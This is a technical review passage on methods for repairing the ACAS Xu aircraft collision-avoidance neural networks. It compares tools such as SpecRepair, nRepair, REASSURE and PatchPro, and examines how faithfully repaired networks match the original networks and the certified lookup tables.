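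The best available evidence on side effects comes from a network that recognises handwritten digits and is similar in design, with six hidden layers of 100 units. Ma and colleagues repaired it on 100 corrupted images at a time, for 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.29% to 95.60% on average with ProRepair, and to 93.44% with APRNN. They repaired the network only at separate points, which constrains it far less than a rule covering a whole box would.

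ProRepair's advantage is clearest on networks with many inputs, because it never lists the corners of the input region. On another digit network, Ma and colleagues required the right answer when each of the 784 pixels could change by up to 0.001, a problem APRNN cannot handle. ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts.

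## Retraining on counterexamples and on suspect neurons

Exact repair and ProRepair both analyse a property's whole box while they change the network. SpecRepair, built by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, takes a simpler approach. It trains the network on a few individual counterexamples and uses a verifier to check the whole box at the end.

### A penalty for each counterexample

SpecRepair first turns a property into a function, f_sat, that is negative exactly when an output violates the property. For φ2, it is

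f_sat(y) = (the highest of the four turn scores) − (the COC score).

If COC scores 0.30 and the next highest score is 0.26, f_sat is −0.04. An "or" in a property becomes a maximum and an "and" becomes a minimum, so φ2 and φ8 don't have to be replaced with stricter properties.

To find a counterexample, SpecRepair searches the box for the input with the lowest f_sat. It uses a general-purpose optimiser that only needs to run the network, not analyse its layers. The optimiser could stop at the first negative value, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that more repairs succeeded when it kept searching for the worst violation it could find.

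SpecRepair then retrains the network to

minimise L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f_sat(N_θ(xᵢ))).

L is the ordinary training loss, measured here on sampled inputs that the original network labelled. Each xᵢ is a counterexample, and its penalty is zero once the network handles it correctly. The weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles after every round of training that fails to correct xᵢ. For the φ2 example, the penalty would start at 0.04 and rise to 0.08 if the first round left the violation unchanged.

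Once the network handles all the known counterexamples, the optimiser searches for new ones. This search is fast but can miss some, so when it finds nothing, SpecRepair runs a verifier called ERAN. Training resumes if ERAN finds a counterexample, and the repair is complete if it proves the property.

### Results on 36 repair tasks

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other methods, allowing three hours per task. These were the last-layer loop by Goldberger and colleagues; nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network; and DL2, used here without a verifier in the loop. ERAN checked every method's results.

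| | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 | Last-layer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks repaired | 28 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| Median agreement with the original advisories | 99.5% | 87.6% | 93.4% | – |
| Median of the average score change | 0.1 | 1,996.1 | 6.03 | – |
| Median time (seconds) | 573.2 | 10.0 | 10,840.7 | 10,832.1 |

SpecRepair's advantage is that it preserved far more advisories. According to the paper's abstract, it also had more successes and a shorter running time than comparable methods, but on ACAS Xu, nRepair repaired one more network and was over 50 times as fast. DL2's time is the total for five settings. DL2 did much better when Tao and Thakur later put it in a loop with a verifier.

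The appendix gives a lower median time for SpecRepair, 299.6 seconds. Most of that time went to verification, which proves that the repair worked. Verification took a median of 264.7 seconds, compared with 13.0 for retraining and 6.5 for the search.

Every method's successes were all on φ2, which accounted for 33 of the 36 tasks. The other three tasks were φ7 on N1,9, φ8 on N2,9, and all five of N2,9's properties together. SpecRepair timed out on both N2,9 tasks, and ERAN could not determine whether SpecRepair's repair of N1,9 was safe.

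Yet φ7, like φ8, is easy to satisfy by adjusting constants in the last layer. Sufficiently raising the constants for the two forbidden advisories, strong left and strong right, ensures that neither ever has the lowest score. Simple bounds on the scores are enough to prove this. The other three scores stay the same, so within the box the advisory changes only where the network used to violate φ7.

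### The repair that changed most of N2,7's advisories

SpecRepair's repaired N2,7 provably satisfies φ2 but gives the original advisory on only 14.5% of test inputs, a poor result that is not apparent from the median agreement. Its scores changed by 0.15 on average, about as much as those of the other repaired networks. Changes this small can still alter the advisory on many inputs where the top scores are close, if they consistently favour one advisory.

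Boetius and colleagues later repaired N2,7 again with an improved version of SpecRepair. Agreement was again 14.5% when the optimiser supplied the counterexamples, but 99.5% when a verifier did, although the average score change was slightly larger with the verifier (0.17 against 0.16). N2,7 could therefore be repaired faithfully, but the average score change did not show which repair was faithful.

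### Whether the loop must end

To study whether a loop like SpecRepair's must end, Boetius and colleagues write repair as

minimise J(θ) subject to f_sat(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

where J measures how badly the network does its original task. This is a robust optimisation problem, meaning that the constraint has to hold for every x in a set, usually an infinite one. The loop solves a series of easier problems instead, each with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far.

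If the loop ends and every round has found the best network for its constraints, the final network is also the best solution to the full problem. It was the best under a few of the constraints, so no network that satisfies all of them can be better. Ordinary training does not guarantee that each round finds the best network.

Their proof that the loop ends for linear models requires the verifier to return the worst counterexample each time. When f_sat is linear in the input, that counterexample is at a corner of the box. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so after at most 32 counterexamples the verifier must return a corner that the model already handles correctly, which means no violations remain.

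The same argument works for a single ReLU neuron. Its output is not linear, but with the other inputs fixed, it either never falls or never rises as one input increases. From any counterexample, we can therefore move each input in turn to one end of its range without reducing the violation. This ends at a corner, so the verifier only has to consider corners.

The loop can run forever if the input set is unbounded. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one adjustable parameter, θ, and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. J is the first output. Setting θ to −1 solves the problem with J equal to 1, but any θ of zero or more makes J zero.

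Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0. Both outputs are zero at x = 0, so x = 0 is a worst counterexample. The optimal correction is to raise θ to 1, but then x = 1 is a counterexample. Raising θ to 2 makes x = 2 a counterexample, and so on. The loop moves further from the solution at −1 each time.

This cannot happen in the same way for φ2. The property sets no upper limit on distance, but each ACAS Xu network accepts only a limited range of inputs, so the box is bounded and so are the counterexamples. The proof for linear models does not apply either, because a network's worst violation can be anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change. There is therefore no finite list of places to check, and the question remains open for bounded boxes.

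### Why any counterexample may not be enough

The repair loop may never end if the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, even for a linear model on a bounded set. Boetius and colleagues give the example of the model θ − x, which must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1. Each repair minimizes J, which here is the size of θ, so it raises θ no further than necessary.

The solution is θ = 1. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would lead to it in one step. But a verifier could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue towards 1/2. Each repair would set θ to the latest counterexample, so θ would always stay below 1/2.

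A safety margin would end this sequence. If every repair had to make f_sat at least 0.0001, θ would rise by more than 0.0001 each time and soon pass 1/2. The same reasoning can apply to a neural network on a bounded box. If its weights stay within fixed limits, f_sat can change only so quickly from one input to the next. Every corrected counterexample is then surrounded by an area of at least a fixed size that contains no violations. New counterexamples must lie outside these areas, and a bounded box has room for only finitely many such counterexamples.

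Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in their experiments, which may help explain why the loop never seemed to run indefinitely. The margin doesn't guarantee that SpecRepair will terminate, because training can fail to correct a counterexample and nothing limits the weights. With five input dimensions, the loop could also take far too many rounds to be practical.

### Cheap counterexamples against the worst ones

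Boetius and colleagues tested whether the quality of counterexamples matters in practice by repairing all 34 networks that violate φ2. They ran ERAN in two modes, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that continued until it found the worst. They also tested SpecRepair's optimiser, using ERAN in the first mode when the optimiser found no counterexample.

| | First counterexample | Worst counterexample | Optimiser, then ERAN |
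|---|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Median agreement | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Despite the theoretical objection, stopping at the first counterexample was the better choice here. Using the worst counterexamples usually meant fewer rounds of repair, but finding them took so long that repair was slower overall in most cases. The three-hour limit caused all the failures on ACAS Xu.

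The optimiser found counterexamples about ten times as fast as ERAN, but the repair as a whole sped up much less. Its counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of repair or to a network that took longer to verify. A simpler search, which followed the network's gradients from ten random starting points, generally found no counterexamples.

The agreement figures come from a grid of more than 24 million inputs, excluding those where the original network violated φ2. They cover only networks that all three versions repaired, which rules out N2,7 because the search for worst counterexamples ran out of time there. The optimiser's median therefore omits its 14.5% result on that network.

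### Choosing neurons by causal attribution

SpecRepair can change all of a network's weights and constants. Other methods look for the neurons most responsible for a fault and change only those. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, present a tool called CARE that chooses them by experiment. It holds a hidden neuron h at a fixed value β, runs the network on sampled inputs, and calculates

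E[y | do(h = β)],

the average of a quantity y that reflects the fault. The "do" means that the tool sets the neuron's value itself, rather than selecting inputs that happen to produce it. For a safety property, y is the score of a desirable advisory. CARE ranks the neurons by their effect on y and selects the top 10%, which is about 30 neurons in an ACAS Xu network.

It then searches for better weights for those neurons with **particle swarm optimisation**, a method that needs no gradients. Each of 20 "particles" is a complete set of candidate weights, w, which moves at a velocity v:

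v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − w) + r₂(g − w), then w ← w + v.

Here p is the best set of weights that particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. "Best" means the lowest value of

(1 − α) · (violation rate) + α · (1 − accuracy).

The search stops when the sampled violation rate is low enough, when ten rounds bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds. (According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Under these equations none would ever move, so the program presumably adds some variation at the start.)

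CARE's ACAS Xu tests covered property φ8 on network N2,9, φ7 on N1,9, and φ2 on N3,3. For each network, the test set contained 10,000 counterexamples and 10,000 inputs that the original network handled correctly. CARE corrected more than 99% of the counterexamples on every network without affecting performance on the other inputs.

The N3,3 result is puzzling. α,β-CROWN proved that N3,3 satisfies φ2, so there should be no counterexamples to sample, let alone 10,000. The experiment may have used a different version of the property, such as the reversed φ2, or a different network under the same name. If it used the reversed version, the network had no φ2 violation to repair.

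### Imitating the network's correct outputs

*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes BIRDNN, a tool that takes its corrections from the network's own correct outputs. BIRDNN samples correct and faulty inputs from the areas where violations occur. For each faulty output, it finds the most similar correct outputs and uses their average as the new training target.

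The average of several permitted outputs can violate the property. For φ8, one output might give COC the lowest score and another might give weak left the lowest, yet weak right could have the lowest score in their average. BIRDNN therefore checks each average against the property and, if the average violates it, uses the single closest correct output instead. It then retrains the whole network on these targets and on ordinary data, weighting the two equally.

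A second version of BIRDNN changes only a few neurons. It adds up each neuron's outputs over the faulty samples and over the correct samples, and selects the ten neurons whose two totals differ most. It then adjusts their weights with the same kind of particle swarm search. Unlike CARE's ranking, this one measures correlation, so it can select a neuron that behaves differently on faulty inputs without causing the fault. The experiments suggest that it is still good enough for these networks, and it needs less computation than CARE's.

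Liang and colleagues compared both versions with CARE and with Veritex, the exact repair tool, on the three networks from the CARE experiments. The times are in seconds:

| | N3,3 | N1,9 | N2,9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritex | 5.0 | over 10,800 | 2,167.2 |
| BIRDNN, whole network | 1.3 | 174.7 | 87.5 |
| CARE | 201.3 | 370.4 | 197.6 |
| BIRDNN, ten neurons | 16.8 | 16.7 | 16.0 |

The ten-neuron version of BIRDNN corrected all 10,000 test counterexamples on each network, whereas CARE left 65 uncorrected on N2,9 and one on N1,9. BIRDNN chose the neurons in less than a tenth of a second, while CARE took 36 to 41 seconds. The whole-network version scored 100% on 5,000 test inputs for each network.

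The running times make BIRDNN look better against Veritex than it is, because Veritex spends most of its time computing the exact output regions that prove the repair worked, and BIRDNN produces no such proof.

### What the samples establish

Liang and colleagues describe BIRDNN's repairs as "probably approximated correct" and give a formula for the probability that the repaired network satisfies the property:

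q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

Here q is the share of inputs that were correct before the repair, u is the share of faulty inputs that the repair corrects, and v is the share of correct inputs that it breaks. Suppose 97% of inputs were correct, and the repair corrects 99.35% of the rest and breaks none. The repaired network is then correct on about 99.98% of inputs. Because it is still wrong on the others, it definitely violates the property, so 99.98% is not the probability that the property holds.

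If a repair corrects all 10,000 independently sampled counterexamples in a test, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of the originally faulty inputs are still faulty, but this does not prove that none are.

Like other drawdown figures, the figures for correct inputs don't show whether the advisories stayed the same. Sun and colleagues measured the violation rate on those inputs, and Liang and colleagues used the same set-up for the ten-neuron experiments.

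CARE's algorithm includes a step called verification, but a network passes that step if its violation rate is below a chosen threshold. Guaranteeing CARE's or BIRDNN's repairs would require running a verifier over the whole box afterwards, and neither paper reports such a proof for its ACAS Xu networks. A different team, Sun and colleagues, published a Shapley-guided method in 2026 that also selects suspect neurons, but they did not test it on ACAS Xu.

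## Adding corrective parts to the network

Retraining and weight editing change weights that the network uses for every input, so a repair for one property can alter advisories in encounters the property doesn't cover. Other methods keep the old weights and add a part that acts only on inputs where the network is wrong. The scores for all other inputs stay the same, so earlier proofs about those inputs remain valid.

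Confining an addition to a property's input box protects more of the network's behavior when the box is small. φ2's box takes up about 0.02% of a network's input space and φ8's about 0.1%, so an addition confined to either box leaves the network's behavior unchanged on almost all inputs. φ7's box covers practically every encounter geometry, so confining a repair to it protects very little.

### Gates and modified copies

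*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes nRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared with SpecRepair. nRepair first uses DeepPoly bounds to try to prove the property over its whole input box. If that fails, it cuts the box in half and tries each half. The original network still handles the pieces that pass. For each piece that still fails after enough cuts, nRepair builds a modified copy of the network and adds a **gate**, a check that sends inputs from that piece to the copy.

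To build a copy, nRepair takes one counterexample from the piece and computes a loss. For φ2 the loss is

exp(y_COC) / Σ exp(yᵢ),

which is high when COC scores far above the other advisories. nRepair then finds the neuron whose output affects this loss most and holds that neuron at the constant value ζ − η∇. Here ζ is the neuron's output at the counterexample, ∇ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output, and η is a step size, 0.35 for ACAS Xu. If the verifier still can't prove the property on the piece, nRepair takes another step. It may change up to 15 neurons, each up to 50 times. One counterexample is usually enough, because the pieces are small and the other counterexamples in a piece resemble it.

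Dong and colleagues ran nRepair on 36 tasks: φ2 on 34 networks, φ7 on N1,9 and φ8 on N2,9. Each task needed 2 to 22 modified copies, and a copy held about three neurons constant on average. The reported success rate of 98.46% is the average share of pieces repaired per network. Four networks, including N1,9, still had at least one unrepaired piece, so only 32 of the 36 provably satisfy their property.

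Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls in one of the remaining pieces, but that may not help much in flight. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that a real-time, unmanned system like ACAS Xu cannot stop and report an error, so it has to correct the output and carry on.

The repaired networks gave the original advisory on 97.51% of test inputs on average, and on 91.67% in the worst case, N5,1. Dong and colleagues left out the original violations and drew all the test inputs from inside the property's box, where the gates operate, which makes the test stricter than it sounds. For φ2, the box covers 0.02% of the input space, so changing 2.5% of the advisories inside it affects about five inputs in a million across the whole space.

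Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found a median agreement of 87.6% for nRepair, which is hard to reconcile with this. The gates cover 0.02% of the input range, so a gated network cannot differ from the original on 12% of inputs spread over the whole range. Bauer-Marquart's team probably tested inside the box or ran the copies without their gates. The median score change they measured, nearly 2,000, is more worrying. Dong and colleagues repaired one property at a time, so a repair of φ2 could push the COC score past φ1's cap of 1,500.

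Experiments on image classifiers show why the gates are needed. Dong and colleagues ran the modified copies of the largest handwritten-digit network on ordinary test images, which the copies were not meant to handle, and average accuracy fell to about 66% of the original network's.

The drawback of a gate is that the scores can jump at the edge of a piece, where the network switches from one set of neurons to another.

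### A patch for each linear region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, avoids such jumps. It starts from an input that produces a faulty output and finds the linear region containing that input. Each hidden unit's on/off state gives one inequality, aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, and together these describe the region.

A **patch function**, p(x) = Cx + d, then corrects the scores. Since the network is linear in the region, a linear program can find the patch that meets the requirement everywhere in the region while keeping the largest correction as small as possible.

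Adding p(x) at every input would change the whole network, so REASSURE also builds a **support function** that equals 1 in the region and falls to 0 just outside it:

- g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)
- s(x) = ReLU(Σ g(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) − m + 1)

Here m is the number of inequalities. The function g is 1 while an inequality holds and reaches 0 once the input overshoots it by 1/γ. The part added to the network is, for each score,

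h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·s(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as any correction p can make. Inside the region s is 1, so h equals ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is just p. Where s is 0, both terms are 0 and the old score stands.

Suppose a one-input network has a faulty region from x = 1 to x = 2, where its output is 0.1 too high, so the patch is −0.1. With γ = 10 and K = 0.1, the correction is −0.1 throughout the region, −0.05 at x = 2.05, and zero from x = 2.1 onwards. A larger γ narrows the strip in which the correction fades. Fu and Li's locality guarantee depends on γ being large enough to keep this strip within the neighbouring regions.

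Tao and colleagues point out that if two adjacent faulty regions have different requirements, the corrections overlap in the fading strips and can make the network violate both requirements on the shared border.

In their collision avoidance experiment, Fu and Li repaired a network from HorizontalCAS (HCAS), an open-source system modelled on early ACAS Xu, rather than one from ACAS Xu itself. The two are easy to confuse because the HCAS network has the same name, N1,4, as an ACAS Xu network. It had 87 faulty linear regions, and each patch added about 66 parameters, for a total of about 5,700.

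This kind of repair covers a whole property only if someone can list every faulty region. REASSURE cannot do this, and Tao and colleagues consider it impractical. For networks as small as ACAS Xu, the exact analysis by Yang and colleagues could produce the list, though it takes an hour or more for the largest boxes.

### One patch for a whole property

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchPro, which trains a second network, P, to correct the original network, N, without needing a list of regions. An indicator checks whether the input x is in the property's box. If it is, the system outputs N(x) + P(x). Otherwise, it outputs N(x).

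Training changes only P. The loss, the cutting of the box into pieces and the final proof all work as in ART.

Chi and colleagues repaired φ2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks, using one patch as large as the original network for each. They compared PatchPro with four other tools, giving the tools that need examples 500 counterexamples per network. They then tested the results on 5,000 other counterexamples and 5,000 general inputs. These are the averages:

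| | Given counterexamples corrected | Other counterexamples corrected | Advisories changed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 20.0 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4.2 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 540.9 |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 16.8 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 21.4 |

PatchPro's 0.0% in the fourth column is almost guaranteed because the patch changes nothing outside φ2's box. If the test inputs were spread evenly over the network's input range, only about one in 5,000 would fall inside the box, so a patch as large as the network could change every advisory there and still score 0.0%. Chi and colleagues give no fidelity figure for the box itself, where Dong and colleagues measured theirs.

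REASSURE's 85.1% is hard to believe because its patches are supposed to be local, and in the same paper's handwritten-digit experiments it lowered accuracy by 0.0 points in every run that finished. If γ was too small, the patches may have spread far beyond their regions, which would also explain how they corrected so many other counterexamples. Chi and colleagues do not discuss the figure.

The comparison has other oddities. PRDNN changed 88.8% of advisories here, although Majd and colleagues corrected faults in N2,9 with weight changes of about 0.001 or less. As in the CARE experiments, the networks include N3,3, which should have no counterexamples to φ2. A mix-up over signs may be the cause, because Chi and colleagues define a network's answer as its highest output, which is the worst-ranked advisory in these networks, and they do not mention reversing the scores. ART's 5.2% matches what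 Yang and colleagues found, so the problem may not affect every row. Still, the table is weak evidence that PRDNN or REASSURE damages ACAS Xu networks.

### Size, speed and later checks

Dong and colleagues report that their repaired networks are 2 to 20 times as large as the originals. This is tolerable for ACAS Xu. At four bytes per parameter, a network with 13,350 parameters takes about 53 KB, so even 22 copies of each of the 35 unsafe networks would take about 41 MB, well below the 120 MB available in older avionics. Only one copy runs for any input, so advisories take hardly any longer to compute. Because the copies are nearly identical, a list of which neurons to hold constant in each piece would serve the same purpose in far less space. Dong and colleagues leave this kind of sharing to future work.

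REASSURE's growth is more serious. By Tao and colleagues' count, each repaired region adds

(inputs + 1) × (outputs + hidden units) + 1

parameters. They repaired 500 regions of a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs and 800 hidden units, and the network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710, about 2,117 times its original size. Classifying one image then took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

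For an ACAS Xu network, the formula gives 1,831 parameters per region, so repairing eight regions would more than double the network's size. Repairing 500 regions in each of the 35 unsafe networks would bring the total to about 130 MB, over the avionics limit. These figures may be too high. The HCAS patches were much smaller than the formula gives, perhaps because only some hidden units matter at a given region's border.

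How an added part connects to the network also affects later verification. With gates, a verifier can check each copy on its own piece of the box. With PatchPro, it can treat N and P as one larger network inside the box and ignore P outside it. A gate around φ2's box on N2,9 can't affect φ3, φ4 or φ8, because their boxes don't overlap with it, so only φ1, which shares the box, needs checking again. Ordinary retraining would require checking all five properties again.

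REASSURE has no such separation because its support functions are part of the network at every input. Each support function can add up to 600 ReLUs, twice as many as the original ACAS Xu network has, and a verifier has to account for all of them. APRNN's repaired networks avoid these problems.

### The case for a simple override

A much simpler addition is a rule that overrides the output. If the input is in a property's box and the scores violate the property, the rule rearranges the scores.

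For φ2, the rule can swap the COC score with the second-highest score. COC then no longer has the highest score, so the property holds. The system acts on the lowest of the five scores, which the swap doesn't touch, so every advisory stays the same. An override can therefore make all the networks satisfy φ2 with 100% fidelity. Any advisories that a repair for φ2 changes are a side effect of the method, since φ2 can be satisfied without changing them.

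φ7 and φ8 do require different advisories, but only at violations. For φ8, the rule can choose whichever of COC and weak left has the lower score. For φ7, it can choose the best of the three advisories that aren't strong turns.

Leino and colleagues build such a rule into a network as a final "self-correcting" layer. Given properties about the order of the scores, the layer finds an order that satisfies all those that apply to the current input. They prove that it keeps the network's top choice whenever the properties permit it. If two properties contradict each other for an input, the layer signals that no valid output exists. The layer handles nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties. The exception is φ1, which limits the value of a score. A separate rule could cap that score at 1,500.

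The guarantee holds for any network weights, so nobody has to verify the network itself for these properties. Finding a valid order can be very slow for complicated properties, but in tests on three datasets, including ACAS Xu, the layer added only 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a system that updates its advice about once a second.

Tao and colleagues tested lookups and give two reasons for preferring weight repair, one of which is running time. Their digit network took 0.2 seconds to process 10,000 images, and 0.26 seconds with a table of corrected points. When the corrections covered whole regions of the input space, the time rose sharply with each region added. However, they used a linear programming solver to decide whether a point lay inside a region. The region for an ACAS Xu property is a box, so the same check takes at most ten comparisons, two for each of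 the network's five inputs.

Their other reason is that a lookup doesn't generalise. This objection is strong for foggy images, where the list is a small sample of the inputs that need correcting, but weaker for ACAS Xu, where the box contains every input the property covers. Some faults may continue past the edge of a box, though. If N2,9 gives a bad advisory when the intruder is just inside φ8's range of bearings, it may well do the same just outside, and neither an override nor a gate would correct that.

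REASSURE and nRepair share this limit. PatchPro is meant to overcome it for image classifiers by giving each new input the patches trained for the class the network predicts. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that these patches can reinforce the mistake if the prediction is wrong. Their ACAS Xu experiment used a single patch for the property's input box.

Fu and Li do not compare REASSURE with a lookup of corrected points, but it has two advantages over one. It corrects every fault in a faulty region, including those nobody has found, and it keeps the scores continuous. An override that covers the whole box also corrects undiscovered faults. Leino and colleagues explain that the full system doesn't know the aircraft's exact state, so it averages the scores over several possible states, weighted by their probability, and picks the advisory with the best average. Continuity has some value here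 because sudden jumps in the scores could make that average less reliable. But it doesn't guarantee a safe result, since scores that satisfy φ8 in every possible state can still average out to a forbidden advisory.

A trained patch could in principle learn the right advisory in the faulty area, which an override cannot do. The properties mostly specify what the network must not do, so an override falls back on the network's next choice, which may also be poor. But nRepair accepts any output that satisfies the property, and PatchPro's loss measures only violations. To learn better advice, a patch would need correct examples from the lookup table, and a system that still stored that part of the table could use its advisories directly.

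## Whether repaired networks still match the lookup table

Researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks to imitate a lookup table, so the natural way to test a repaired network is to compare it with the table, state by state. Studies that repair ACAS Xu networks do not make this comparison, because the table's data are not public. Some compare the repaired network with the unrepaired one. Others check only that outputs that satisfied the property before the repair still do, and several report no fidelity figure.

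### The unrepaired network as the answer key

Yang and colleagues replaced the missing data in the same way as ART. For each network, they drew 10,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs uniformly at random from the input range and labelled each with the unrepaired network's output. Leino and colleagues reused ART's test inputs. Boetius and colleagues also sampled their training data at random, but tested on a regular grid of more than 24 million inputs.

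The unrepaired network scores 100% by definition on a test of agreement with its own outputs, even where those outputs are wrong. N2,9, for example, disagreed with the lookup table at the φ8 counterexample that Katz and colleagues found. At that point, a repair that restored the table's advisory would score worse than one that left the fault in place.

A test set of 5,000 uniform samples rarely includes an input that violates a property. φ2's box takes up about 0.02% of the input range, so a test set has about one input inside it. At most about 5% of the box violates φ2, so at most about one test set in 20 would contain a violation. This helps explain why Leino and colleagues' self-correcting layer agreed with the original on 100% of test inputs for all 36 networks then counted as unsafe. The layer changes a network's output only where it violates a property, and the test sets contain almost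 no such inputs.

A repaired network that closely matches the original also keeps most of the original's disagreements with the lookup table. For example, if the original matches the table on 95% of a set of states and the repaired network matches the original on 99.8% of that set, the repaired network matches the table on between 94.8% and 95.2% of it.

### What the fidelity figures measure

The methods differ in what they compare, where they sample and what they count as unchanged:

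| Method | Reference | Sample | Region sampled | An input counts as kept if | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART with refinement | unrepaired network | 5,000 random inputs | whole input range | the advisory is the same | 96.23% (mean) |
| Exact minimal repair | unrepaired network | 5,000 random inputs | whole input range | the advisory is the same | 99.83% (mean) |
| Self-correcting layer | unrepaired network | 5,000 random inputs | whole input range | the advisory is the same | 100% |
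| SpecRepair, improved version | unrepaired network | over 24 million grid inputs, without counterexamples | whole input range | the advisory is the same | 99.6% (median) |
| PatchPro | unrepaired network | 5,000 inputs | not stated | the advisory is the same | 100.0% (mean) |
| nRepair | unrepaired network | inputs without violations | the property's box | the advisory is the same | 97.51% (mean) |
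| PRDNN | φ8 | 5,466 inputs without violations | φ8's box | the output still satisfies φ8 | 100% |
| APRNN, 24-box repair | φ1 to φ4 and φ8 | 283,772,487 inputs without violations | outside the 24 repaired boxes | the output still satisfies all five | 99.40% |

The figures for ART, exact repair and SpecRepair can reveal widespread changes, such as those ART makes when it retrains the whole network, but they reveal almost nothing about the property's own input box. nRepair's figure covers only that box, so comparing its 97.51% with ART's 96.23% does not show which method is more faithful.

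The size of SpecRepair's grid is consistent with 30 values for each of the five inputs, since 30⁵ is 24.3 million. Such a grid would have thousands of points in φ2's box, enough to give a separate figure for it, but Boetius and colleagues report only the total.

The PRDNN and APRNN figures count only violations, so they miss cases where a repair changes one advisory to another that the property also permits. APRNN's figure also counts every input outside all five properties' boxes as kept, whatever the repair does to its advisory, because such an input cannot violate any of the properties. Tao and colleagues do not state how many of their 284 million test inputs were outside all the boxes. For the same overall figure, a larger number would mean that the repair did worse inside the boxes.

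PREPARED, ProRepair and APRNN's repair of all five properties have no row because their ACAS Xu experiments include no measure of this sort.

### What zero losses can establish

PRDNN's repair broke none of 5,466 test inputs. If the test inputs were independent and the repair broke a share p of all inputs, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)⁵⁴⁶⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.055%. So we can be 95% confident that the repair breaks at most 0.055% of inputs, or about one in 1,800.

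That limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. PRDNN's test inputs came from φ8's box, so the limit does not cover the other 99.9% of the input range. If they came from a few two-dimensional slices, as the counterexamples in the same experiment did, they do not represent the whole box well either.

With a uniform sample of the whole range, a repair could change every advisory in φ2's box and still pass with no losses, because the box is smaller than the 0.055% limit. Taking more samples would lower the limit, but sampling the box separately would be more efficient.

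### The chosen advisory and the five scores

Boetius and colleagues measure both the share of unchanged advisories and the average change in the scores. A repair can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Their repair of N2,7 barely changed the scores but changed most advisories, whereas adding 1,000 to all five scores would keep every advisory the same.

The scores matter because the full system averages them over several possible states. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and a repair raises the weak left score by 0.2 in both:

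| | COC | Weak left, before | Weak left, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Second state | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The advisory with the lowest score wins. In each state taken alone, the repair doesn't change the winner, which is COC in the first state and weak left in the second. But when the scores are averaged across the two states, the winner changes from weak left to COC. A fidelity test on single states would show 100% agreement and not detect this change.

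The same problem arises with several intruders, because the system combines the scores for each intruder before it chooses an advisory. A test of the scores should therefore compare the differences between the five advisories' scores, which determine the choice, and ignore any shift that all five share.

### Uniform samples and real encounters

Uniform sampling weights all states equally, though some matter far more than others. If an intruder is 30,000 feet away and both aircraft fly straight, they will pass within 500 feet of each other only if their relative motion points within about one degree of a direct hit. If the bearing is random, only about one state in 190 meets this condition. In most of the others, the aircraft are moving apart or will miss each other by a wide margin.

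The usual averages also give each network equal weight, even though some run far more often than others. Most of a flight has no conflict, so the networks whose previous advisory was COC run far more often than N4,1, which runs only when the last advisory was strong left and the aircraft are at the same altitude or about to be. A better test would weight states by how often they occur in simulated encounters. Those simulations would have to use the repaired network's advisories, because the advisories affect which states come next.

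Clear-of-conflict (COC) also distorts fidelity figures because it is the correct advisory in most states. If COC were correct in 95% of a sample, a network that always output COC would score 95%. Fidelity should therefore be reported separately for states where the reference gives COC and states where it gives a turn.

### How far the original networks are from a real table

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give separate figures of this kind. They had access to the certified ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, and compared five of the unrepaired networks with them. They chose the first network for each previous advisory:

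| Network | Agreement where the table advises COC | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| N1,1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| N2,1 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| N3,1 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| N4,1 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| N5,1 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

When the table advises a turn, these networks give a different advisory 30% to 43% of the time. An overall average could hide this, because N1,1 would still score 95.7% if COC were the correct advisory in 95% of states.

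The networks' designers reported much closer agreement with their own table, including a match on 90–94% of the turning advisories. That figure is for the earlier single network, so it does not directly measure how well the 45 small ones match.

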